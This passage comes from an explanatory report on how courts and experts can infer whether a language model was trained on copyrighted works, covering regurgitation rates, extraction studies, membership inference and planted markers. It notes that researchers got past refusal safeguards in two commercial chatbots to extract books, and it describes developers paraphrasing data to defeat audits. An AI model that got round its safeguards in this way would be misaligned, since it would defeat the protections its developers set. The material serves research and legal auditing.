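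The definition of a match could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's figure counts verbatim text, and a verbatim run ends at the first changed word. This matters for copies like GPT-4's version of the taxi article. If a model changed every twentieth word of a 400-word article, no exact run would be longer than 19 words, so a test that required 25 consecutive matching words would miss the copy. An expert who allowed for small edits would find it.

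Counting paraphrases too would raise the number further but weaken the legal claim, because Stein has already ruled in the same litigation that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. The most informative count would probably cover near-verbatim passages long enough to contain a newspaper's own expression, and list those that came from retrieval separately.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Most ChatGPT conversations are not about old news articles, and including them lowers OpenAI's percentage. If the plaintiffs' earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200 potentially relevant conversations was right, and all 24 matches were among them, the rate within that group would be between 2 and 12 percent. That rate would better indicate how often matches occur when a conversation touches on the plaintiffs' articles. For damages, the number of copies may matter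 more than any percentage.

According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' experts found similarly low rates: 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002 percent for Ziff Davis, 0.000008 percent for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002 percent for the Intercept. The Intercept's figure can't be a share of the 20 million conversations, because even a single match would be 0.000005 percent. Its expert must have used a larger collection or counted something other than conversations, so the rates may not be comparable with one another or with OpenAI's. In the authors' case, MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the rate for books is no more than 0.00007 percent of logs, which would be 14 conversations in 20 million.

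The low rates also partly reflect what users ask for. Over 95 percent of the Times articles in the case date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two thirds from before 1981. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for a 1970s news story, so the logs contain few requests that could have reproduced text from these articles.

Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis tried to get the models to reproduce articles themselves, using more than 250 million prompts and models that the public can't access. OpenAI stresses that they got only parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those. But 2.6 percent is 26,000 articles in every million, while only roughly one in every 830,000 ordinary conversations contained a match. The gap suggests that the models can reproduce parts of many articles, even though users almost never see those parts.

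## If a model repeats a text, was that text in its training data?

If a model repeats a long, distinctive passage that neither the prompt nor a retrieval tool supplied, the passage was usually in its training data. A model that was not trained on a page of a novel has almost no chance of producing that page word for word. Shorter matches are weaker evidence, and even a perfect match doesn't show which copy of the novel the developer used.

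### The odds of a chance match

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt *c* and a passage of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

P(passage | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × ... × P(xₙ | c, x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the probability of the next correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens so far. The product shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of even 0.01, its tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.91. The model must repeatedly give the correct token a high probability, including at points where a novelist could have chosen many other words.

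Someone who can't see these probabilities has to sample. If a passage has probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.01, an even chance takes 69 tries and a 95 percent chance takes 299.

To tell whether 0.01 is suspiciously high, an expert needs to know how the same model does on text it can't have seen. A good model writes fluent English, so it will complete many common phrases correctly without having memorized them. Developers sometimes compare a model to a monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually type anything, but the comparison doesn't account for this fluency.

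In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model repeats text it was not trained on. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from after. They then checked whether the model's most likely continuation of each passage matched the real one. With ten-token continuations, it matched for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the passages not used in training, which is the test's false positive rate. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, and the second came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Researchers usually require 50 tokens because short passages produce false positives.

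An expert can turn the comparison into a formal test. She calculates the probability of the disputed passage and of *N* similar passages that the model can't have seen, and then computes

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, the p-value is one in a thousand. That error rate applies to a single passage. An expert who used the same cutoff to test 10,000 passages from a book the model had never seen should expect about ten false alarms.

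The unseen passages also have to resemble the disputed one. For *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections, the best comparison would be a novel that the same author published after the model's training ended. Cooper and colleagues made four such comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each paired a book from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had used in training, with a later book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, no 50-token passage in the later books had a probability above 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 0.01 is ten billion billion times more likely than that, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

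The same experiment shows that a model can memorize text that no user will ever see in its output. By this standard, Llama had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 tries per passage would reliably produce only 12.3 percent of the book word for word. If the chance of producing a passage is 10⁻²¹ per try, a user sending a thousand prompts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce it reliably.

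### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Models memorize some books much more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, used the first 50 as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent.

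Most models had memorized very little of most books, but there were large exceptions. At a stricter threshold of 1 percent, the extracted passages covered 91 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for Llama 3.1 70B, 25 percent for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4 percent for Pythia 12B, although all three models had trained on Books3. No model's extracted passages covered more than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

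Averages hide this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could truthfully cite the first figure and a plaintiff the second, but another author could not infer from either how much of her own book the model had memorized. The researchers conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization.

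They also checked the method on text that the models shouldn't have memorized. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were widely quoted text, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama was trained, the most likely passage, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, had a probability 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

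The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the chapter headings, and had it continue the text. It produced a near-exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 on 13 books published before 2020. They gave each model only a short opening from the book. Because they could not see the training data, they counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

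| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the companies. Most of the other runs recovered 10 percent of the book or less.

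These results are convincing because only matches of at least 100 words counted. GPT-4.1 wrote a version of *A Game of Thrones* in which a shadow, "tall and gaunt", emerges from the trees, much as one does in the novel, and it scored zero. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published in July 2025 and got nothing from it. The control has limited value because they also got nothing from *The Duchess War*, which is in Books3, but a 6,000-word match hardly needs one.

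### Short matches and helpful prompts

The percentage of a book that a model reproduces can be much weaker evidence than the long verbatim passages reported with it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on published books. They then gave the models plot summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and prompted them to write each excerpt 100 times. They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, including single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, which suggests that the text was in the weights before the fine-tuning.

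In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), Cooper, who co-wrote the extraction studies above, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the percentages. Each percentage is the share of the book's words that fall in a run of five or more words also found in any output. Testing a book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, which together contain about 100 times as much text as the book. With that much text, ordinary phrases like "two cups on the table" will often match by coincidence.

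The plot summaries make coincidental matches more likely because they give the model the names and events in the right order. Cooper imagines a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh. A capable model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which could match eight words of the book without memorization. Liu and colleagues removed phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but that would not remove this one because the summary words it differently.

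Cooper found that in 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 percent although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words. A control run by Liu and colleagues showed a similar pattern. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4 percent while its longest matching run stayed at 18 words. In their conference abstract, Liu and colleagues call the result of synthetic fine-tuning "near-zero extraction," which is a fair description of the long passages but not of the 19.4 percent coverage.

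As another control, in the version of their paper dated 16 September 2026, the researchers compared books with outputs written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11 percent, against 35 to 49 percent in the main experiments, so chance overlap can't explain most of the coverage. But the unrelated outputs came from unrelated summaries, so this control can't show how much a summary of the right book helps. Measuring that would require running the whole procedure on a book published after the models' training. Until then, an expert can rely on the 460-word passages but shouldn't tell a court that a model has memorized 90 percent of a book.

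According to Cooper, current and prospective plaintiffs have asked about citing the study. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 to generate. The method also requires a copy of each book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order, so it is not a practical alternative to buying a novel. This weakens an argument about lost sales but has no bearing on whether the text is in the weights.

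A prompt can help even more by containing the text itself. In a larger version of the *Star Trek* experiment described earlier, Cooper and colleagues told a model to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages it had never seen, and it succeeded equally often with both. Subtler methods can fail in the same way. One earlier team searched for prompts that would make a model output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, so it can't show that Gretzky's line is in the weights, though it may well be.

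### Which copy did the model learn from?

Once an expert has ruled out chance, the prompt and, with a hosted chatbot, retrieval as explanations for the repetition, she knows that the passage was in the training data. But it may have come from a review, a fan site or a different edition. In Cooper and colleagues' study of 200 books, the seven largest models all reproduced the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotes that appear all over the internet. A model can learn those lines without anyone having copied the novel.

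When a model repeats long passages from all over a book, this suggests that it was trained on a fuller source than scattered quotations. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest passages they had recovered from each book and searched for them in two collections of web text, each with around four trillion tokens. About 90 percent of the very longest passages had no exact match, but when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13 percent of passages over 150 words were missing from both collections. Most of the long passages were therefore on the open web in some form, but the rest are hard to explain unless the model was trained on a more complete copy.

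The researchers also found that 80 of their 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. They call this and the missing passages "strong circumstantial evidence" that some of the models had trained on complete pirated copies. The evidence that the copies were complete is reasonably good, but the evidence that they were pirated is weak, because these collections contain so many well-known books that most of the 81 would probably be in them wherever the developers got their copies. A model trained on a scan of a purchased novel would recite the same sentences.

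Small differences between editions can sometimes help identify which one a model was trained on. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter* uses the British spelling "Mum", but in a passage of Llama's output that Cooper reproduces, Ginny Weasley says "Mom". Llama's developer did train on the Books3 copy, so the most likely explanation is that the training data also included text from an American edition, though the model might have Americanized the word on its own. Either way, someone who had only the output would have guessed an American edition and missed the Books3 copy.

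### Exhibit J and the argument over contrived prompts

The Times's complaint against OpenAI relies on inferring a model's training data from its output. It cites memorized articles as "further evidence of being trained using unauthorized copies of Times Works". The New York Times (2023) attached a hundred examples as Exhibit J. For each one, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the beginning of an article and printed the reply beside the real text, with the matching words in red.

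Some of the prompts run to several paragraphs, while others are very short. For an article about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the prompt was "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included". GPT-4 continued with "an obscure iPhone game" and matched the article exactly for more than 80 words.

A single token can also make a model stop reciting a text. GPT-4 followed an article about murder hornets almost word for word until it reached "On a cold morning in early December, two". The article continues "and a half miles to the north", but GPT-4 wrote "dozen government and university scientists" and went on to describe a meeting in Olympia, Washington. With a different random choice at that point, it might have kept following the article.

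OpenAI answered in January 2024 that the newspaper was "not telling the full story", as Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg. It later claimed that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to get the articles. The Times replied that it had needed only the first few words or sentences of each one, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), a study by outside researchers, also reports extracting some of the Exhibit J articles.

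The exhibit's introduction does not give the number of attempts behind each example. In March 2026, OpenAI was still trying to get the prompts and outputs the Times had used and to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). In June, the New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) still cited Exhibit J.

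Even a very large number of attempts would not much weaken the inference that the model was trained on the text. Suppose the Times needed 10,000 tries to get one example. If an unseen 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, as in the Llama experiment, 10,000 tries raise the chance of a match to only 10⁻¹⁷. GPT-4 is a different model and news articles may be more predictable than novels, so the true probability could be much higher, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude higher before luck became a serious explanation. Long prompts don't explain the matches either, because they don't contain the words that follow.

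OpenAI's objection that the Times hand-picked its examples is stronger. A hundred such examples can't show what share of the newspaper's archive is in the weights. They also can't show that OpenAI took the articles from the Times's own website, because other sites may have republished them.

Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the first studies to extract training data from large models, has complained that both sides in these lawsuits misread such research. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he explains that he studies leaks of private information, so he looks for the worst case and has little reason to keep counting once he has shown that leaks happen. His totals are therefore lower bounds, and much of the text he extracts is boilerplate with little or no creative expression.

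According to one court filing, only 109 of 175 million generated images in a study Carlini co-wrote were copies or near-copies of training images. The researchers had tested 350,000 training images and generated 500 pictures for each, so the right denominator is 350,000 and the rate is 500 times higher. Carlini warns against using even the corrected rate in a copyright case, because a study that looked for copied art might have found much more. In another study, his team checked 1,800 GPT-2 outputs by hand and found that 600 were memorized. Some people have since cited this as 600 examples out of billions.

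He advises lawyers to collect their own evidence. This seems right, because results vary so much between books and models. A study of *Harry Potter* in Llama shows that extraction is possible, but it is poor evidence about another novel in another company's model.

### When nothing comes out

Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. The clearest example is *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data of every Llama and Pythia model that Cooper and colleagues tested, yet they could extract almost none of it.

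The result can also depend on the length of the prompt. The same researchers extracted about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. An expert who used only the shorter prompts would have missed most of what the model had memorized.

Safeguards on commercial services can stop a model from reciting text it has memorized. GPT-4.1 recited *Harry Potter* to the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue, but that refusal is not evidence that the second chapter is missing from its weights. OpenAI's regurgitation filter can also make a test fail now on an article that ChatGPT would have recited in the past.

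Repeated failures put an upper limit on the probability that a model will produce a passage. After *n* failures, an expert can be 95 percent confident that the probability is below about 3/*n*. If she gets nothing in 300 tries, she can rule out a probability above about 1 percent with that confidence, but a passage with a probability of 0.1 percent would still count as extracted in the study of 200 books. The limit applies only to the prompt and settings she used.

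Extraction therefore helps famous authors most. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads and the share of it that their models reproduced, though that share includes the questionable five-word matches. *Exploring an Agenda on Memorization-based Copyright Verification* describes a "disconnect" between a legal system that requires evidence of verbatim memorization and technology that can rarely produce it. A little-known novelist will probably extract none of her book from a model even if the developer trained it on every page, so she may have to rely on statistical tests that don't require the model to repeat her text.

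## Can statistics show that a work was used when the model does not repeat it?

Statistics can give good evidence that a developer trained a model on a large collection of works if an expert can compare those works with very similar ones that the developer didn't use. Statistics can rarely settle whether the developer used one particular book. An author can get a firmer answer if she plants a random marker in her text before the developer collects it.

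### How predictable is the text?

Training on a passage makes it slightly more predictable to the model. The change is often far too small for the model to recite the passage, but an expert may still be able to measure it. Membership inference, a statistical test from privacy research, uses such traces to judge whether an item was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) found that models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon could reveal whether a particular record was in their training data. One of the datasets contained hospital discharge records, where even the presence of a record is sensitive.

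The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words the author actually wrote. For a text of *n* tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log P(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)]

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses a simple version as an illustration, in which the expert sets a threshold and reports that any text with a lower loss was used in training. But loss mostly measures how predictable the writing is. Legal boilerplate has a low loss in almost any model, and an experimental poem may have a high loss even if the developer trained the model on it.

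A stronger test corrects for this with a reference model whose developer did not train it on the text:

score(x) = loss of the reference model on x − loss of the disputed model on x

A high score means the disputed model predicts the text better than one would expect from the writing alone. Researchers sometimes train many reference models to learn how much the score varies by chance. They can afford this for a small model, but hardly for one the size of GPT-4.

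### What a positive result is worth

The true positive rate is the share of used works that a test correctly flags. The false positive rate, as before, is the share of unused works that it wrongly flags. A positive result changes the odds that the developer used a work as follows:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Suppose a test catches 10 percent of used works and wrongly flags 1 percent of unused ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a work was used by 10. If other evidence put the probability of use at 10 percent, a positive result raises it to about 53 percent, because the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9. Out of 1,000 novels, 100 of them used, the test would flag 10 used novels and 9 unused ones.

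The starting probability matters as much as the test. If it was 1 percent, the same positive result raises it only to about 9 percent, and if it was 50 percent, to about 91 percent. An author therefore gains most from the test when she already has other evidence, such as a record that the developer downloaded a pirated collection containing her book. A negative result barely helps the developer, lowering a probability of 10 percent to about 9 percent, because this test misses 90 percent of used works.

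Many studies instead report the AUC (or AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen work used in training scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still identify very few of the used works at a false positive rate that a court would tolerate.

### An experiment with a twin

When a test fails, researchers seldom know whether training left no trace or the test missed it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found a way to distinguish the two. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small version of the open model from the previous section. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has also published the order of the training data. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair. They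 then re-ran a late stage of the training, 50 billion tokens long, with the chosen documents inserted. For comparison, they used the institute's own run, which was almost identical but lacked those documents.

Inserting a document once left a measurable trace. Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document became more predictable relative to its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But the probability of each token changed by only about 2 percent on average, and the change varied widely between documents. With the twin as the reference model, the test had an AUC of 0.767 and detected 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document detected 8.8 percent. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6 percent.

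Some texts are easier to detect. The basic test detected 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when the researchers set the threshold using posts from the same site that were not in the training data. The test also detected scientific papers more often when they were repeated in the training data: 6 percent of those that appeared once, 14 percent of those that appeared twice, 41 percent at four copies and 79 percent at eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

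These results are discouraging for the novelist who wrote *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections. If the developer trained on a single copy, the test will probably miss it. If the book was widely copied on the web, the test has a fair chance of detecting it, but so does extraction, which is easier to explain to a jury. OLMo 2 1B is also tiny by commercial standards, and the results for a much larger model could differ in either direction. At least for this model, a developer couldn't argue that later chatbot training erases the evidence, because 89 percent of the average effect remained after Banaei and colleagues put both twins through the official chatbot training.

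### The false-positive argument

Banaei and colleagues could measure their error rates because they controlled the training data, but a plaintiff has no such control. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that she therefore can't establish a false positive rate, and that without one her positive result is not convincing evidence.

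Zhang and colleagues argue that to accuse a developer of using a certain novel, an expert needs to know how often her test would flag that novel if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without the novel, probably many times, and the plaintiff has neither the data nor the money to do that. Experts instead run the test on other works that the developer can't have used and count how many it flags. This is a fair substitute only if the disputed novel is like a random pick from those works, and Zhang and colleagues think it almost never is.

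The comparison works are usually ones published after the training data was collected. They mention new people and events and follow newer fashions in style and subject. A model may predict them less accurately for those reasons alone, so the older novel would look "used" even if the developer had never touched it. *Membership Inference Attacks Can't Prove that a Model Was Trained*, a blog post by the researchers, reports that at least nine datasets commonly used to evaluate these tests have such a flaw. Simple programs that consulted no model distinguished the supposedly used texts from the unused ones better than the published tests did. If one group contains Wikipedia articles about 2014 and the other contains articles about 2023, a program that looks for dates will separate them very well.

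An expert could narrow the gap by comparing works from just before and just after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues reply that this helps only authors who published in that window. A developer may also have collected a particular website long before the official cutoff, so it used none of the works the expert is testing. And some training data may come from after the cutoff, as OpenAI has acknowledged about its own models, so the model may have been trained on works the expert assumes were unused.

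Using unpublished drafts for comparison avoids the problem of dates, but a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and publication itself changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text of the book, because the book is famous.

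The same objection is much weaker against extraction. In the Llama experiment described earlier, the gap between an extracted passage and the best passage in a later novel was at least 19 orders of magnitude, and no change in literary fashion could explain that. Membership inference relies on differences of a few percent, which a slightly mismatched comparison can easily produce.

Banaei and colleagues measured how large the mismatch can be. Training a model on thousands of scientific papers also made papers outside the training data more predictable to it. This effect was nearly twice that of adding a paper to the training data. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, because they would all have been more predictable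 for the same reason.

### Collections are easier than single works

The best reply to Zhang and colleagues is that a fair comparison can work very well for a group of documents. Suppose an expert has 13 pairs of very similar articles, each with one the developer may have used and one it can't have used. If the developer used none of them, each pair is like a coin toss, and the suspect article will score higher in ten or more pairs only about 4.6 percent of the time. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted document scored higher 85 percent of the time. At that rate, the suspect article would usually score higher in ten or more of the 13 pairs.

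Researchers call this approach dataset inference. Banaei and colleagues used a version that also counts the size of each difference, and found that 13 pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting the collection at the 5 percent significance level. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was a separate run on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was a published checkpoint from before the final stage of training. A newspaper with a large archive could collect that many. A novelist with one book could split it into chapters, but the chapters would share a style and a subject, so any mismatch with the comparison book would affect them all.

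The coin flips made the pairs fair, but a newspaper suing over old articles has no coin flips. Its best substitute might be articles that the developer's crawler missed by accident, for instance because a server was down. Only the developer's records would show which articles those were.

Discovery could supply such records, along with old checkpoints to use as reference models. Zhang and colleagues accept that their argument is about plaintiffs who can't access the training data. But a plaintiff who can search the data for her novel hardly needs a statistical test, so the test is most useful when the data is incomplete or gone but the models survive.

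Better statistics alone won't remove the difficulty. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a method for limiting the share of flagged works that were not actually used, but the method still needs a sample of unused works for comparison. The claim that such tests "cannot prove" a work was used is therefore too strong for a large collection with a well-matched comparison group, but about right for an author with one book and no access to the developer's files.

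### The O'Reilly books

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied membership inference to a commercial product. They took 34 technical books from the publisher O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI, and split them into 13,962 paragraphs. Most of the text was behind a paywall.

The method is a multiple-choice quiz. The model is given a real paragraph and three paraphrases written by another model, and has to pick the real one. The researchers repeated each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, but GPT-4o picked the real paragraph 78 percent of the time even in books published after its training cutoff. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that a book was used in training. The model would have to score higher on books that OpenAI could have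 used than on books published after the cutoff.

For the paywalled text, GPT-4o scored an AUROC of 0.82 at the level of whole books. GPT-4o Mini, with the same cutoff, scored 0.56, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54. The GPT-4o result rests on 24 books, 19 published before the cutoff and five after. The older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, they got a result this high 1.4 percent of the time.

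With just five newer books, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The researchers also found that parts of two of the five had been available before the cutoff as early-release drafts. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the true difference is probably larger than the study reports, but only three clean comparison books remain. The researchers tried to rule out changes in style over time by testing hypothetical earlier cutoff dates, and found weaker differences. GPT-4o Mini's low score also suggests that time alone doesn't explain the result, though a smaller model may retain less.

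The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was trained on some of the paywalled text. It doesn't show which of the 19 books OpenAI used or where it got them. Every book tested was in the pirated collection LibGen, but quotations elsewhere on the web could have contributed to the result. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three authors, runs the publisher, and its foundation paid for part of the work. The researchers disclose both facts and call the findings preliminary.

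### If the developer rewrites the data

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, consider a developer that expects to face such a test. In their setup, a prosecutor accuses the developer of having a text in its training data, which the judge can't see. The developer may paraphrase all of the data before training.

The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on five collections of text and ran nine tests. The strongest test compared the model with a reference model. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it identified 12 to 20 percent of the texts when the researchers had trained on the originals, and 3 to 8 percent of the originals when they had trained on paraphrases. When the paraphrases also left out names, numbers and document structure, it identified 1 to 6 percent. AI judges graded the answers of the models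 trained on paraphrases at least as highly on average as those of the models trained on originals, so a developer would have lost little quality by paraphrasing. These figures come from a light form of fine-tuning. When the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights, the tests still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 despite the paraphrasing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is a serious problem for an outsider with no other evidence, but less so in an American lawsuit, where judges have ordered developers to open their training data. A project to paraphrase millions of books would also leave many internal records, and the developer would have to copy each book to rewrite it. If the rewriting removed all of the author's wording, a weak result may be correct, because copyright protects her expression and not the facts she reports.

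In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) show that deliberately planting text in the training data can make existing tests much less accurate than random guessing. They also prove a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to this kind of tampering.

### Access and similarity as games

In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues try to define what would count as a convincing accusation. They describe two games between a plaintiff and a defendant, modeled on the proof of copying that US courts ask for.

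In the access game, the defendant flips a coin to decide whether to include the disputed work in the model's training data. The plaintiff sees the model and the rest of the training data and has to say whether the work was used. Her accusation is strong if her method has a true positive rate of at least α and a false positive rate of at most β, with α large and β small. In the similarity game, she tries to reconstruct the work from the model using only partial information about it, such as a caption. The game measures how often her version is close enough to the original.

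The games also give the defendant something to prove, namely that no method with a false positive rate of β could do better than α. A developer can guarantee this with differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise to limit the influence of any one item. If ε is the privacy setting (lower is stricter) and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, then

α ≤ e^ε × β + δ

The strictest setting in the experiments was ε = 5. With β at 1 percent, the formula then gives an upper bound of 148 percent on the true positive rate, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Keeping the bound below 10 percent would require an ε under about 2.3. The noise still made the tests Saha and colleagues ran on fine-tuned language and image models noticeably less successful. Filtering the models' outputs, another proposed protection, made little difference.

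The access game clearly defines what an expert should show. But it uses the same false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues say nobody can measure for a commercial model, because measuring it would require retraining the model without the work. The game also sets a higher standard than copyright law, where access usually means a reasonable opportunity to copy the work.

### Planting a marker before publication

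An author who plans ahead can avoid having to find comparison works. She generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to hide in the web page that carries her text, and keeps the other 999 secret. Years later, an expert ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss on each.

If the developer never used the page, the draw could not have affected its model, so the published string is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it ranks first is one in 1,000, which gives a first-place result a p-value of 0.001.

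Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit on false positives holds however the developer trained the model and whatever else it trained on. The proof assumes that the author chose at random and that the choice didn't affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code should meet the second condition, because hardly anyone will read it or write about it, but a randomly chosen name for the heroine would not, for the same reason as "Leo Osborne". In court, the author would also need to prove that she made the choice before publication, perhaps by depositing the full list with a third party.

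An insensitive test is still valuable if its false positive rate is low. If the marker test detected only 10 percent of used pages, a first-place rank would still multiply the odds that a page was used by about 100, raising a probability of 10 percent to about 92 percent.

The main weakness is probably low sensitivity. A short string that appears once may leave almost no trace, so an author would want to repeat it on many pages. Developers often delete duplicates and gibberish when they clean their data, and either step could remove the string. Meeus and colleagues earlier proposed a similar kind of hidden text, called copyright traps. Zhang and colleagues point out that this proposal did not use the ranking test, so it lacks the same guarantee.

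A watermark spreads the marker through the text itself. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the writer, or more likely an AI model, favors the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also favor them slightly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a passage contains 28 green words where chance would produce about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion. They report that researchers have detected training on watermarked text with high confidence when it made up as little as 5 percent of the training data. The method suits companies that produce text in bulk. A single novelist could not write 5 percent of a commercial model's training data, and few novelists would let software choose their words.

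A marker also can't show whose copy the developer took, because a pirate site that copied the author's page would have copied the string too. A publisher could get around this by planting a different string in each place it publishes, such as one for subscribers and another for the public site.

### Does one model come from another?

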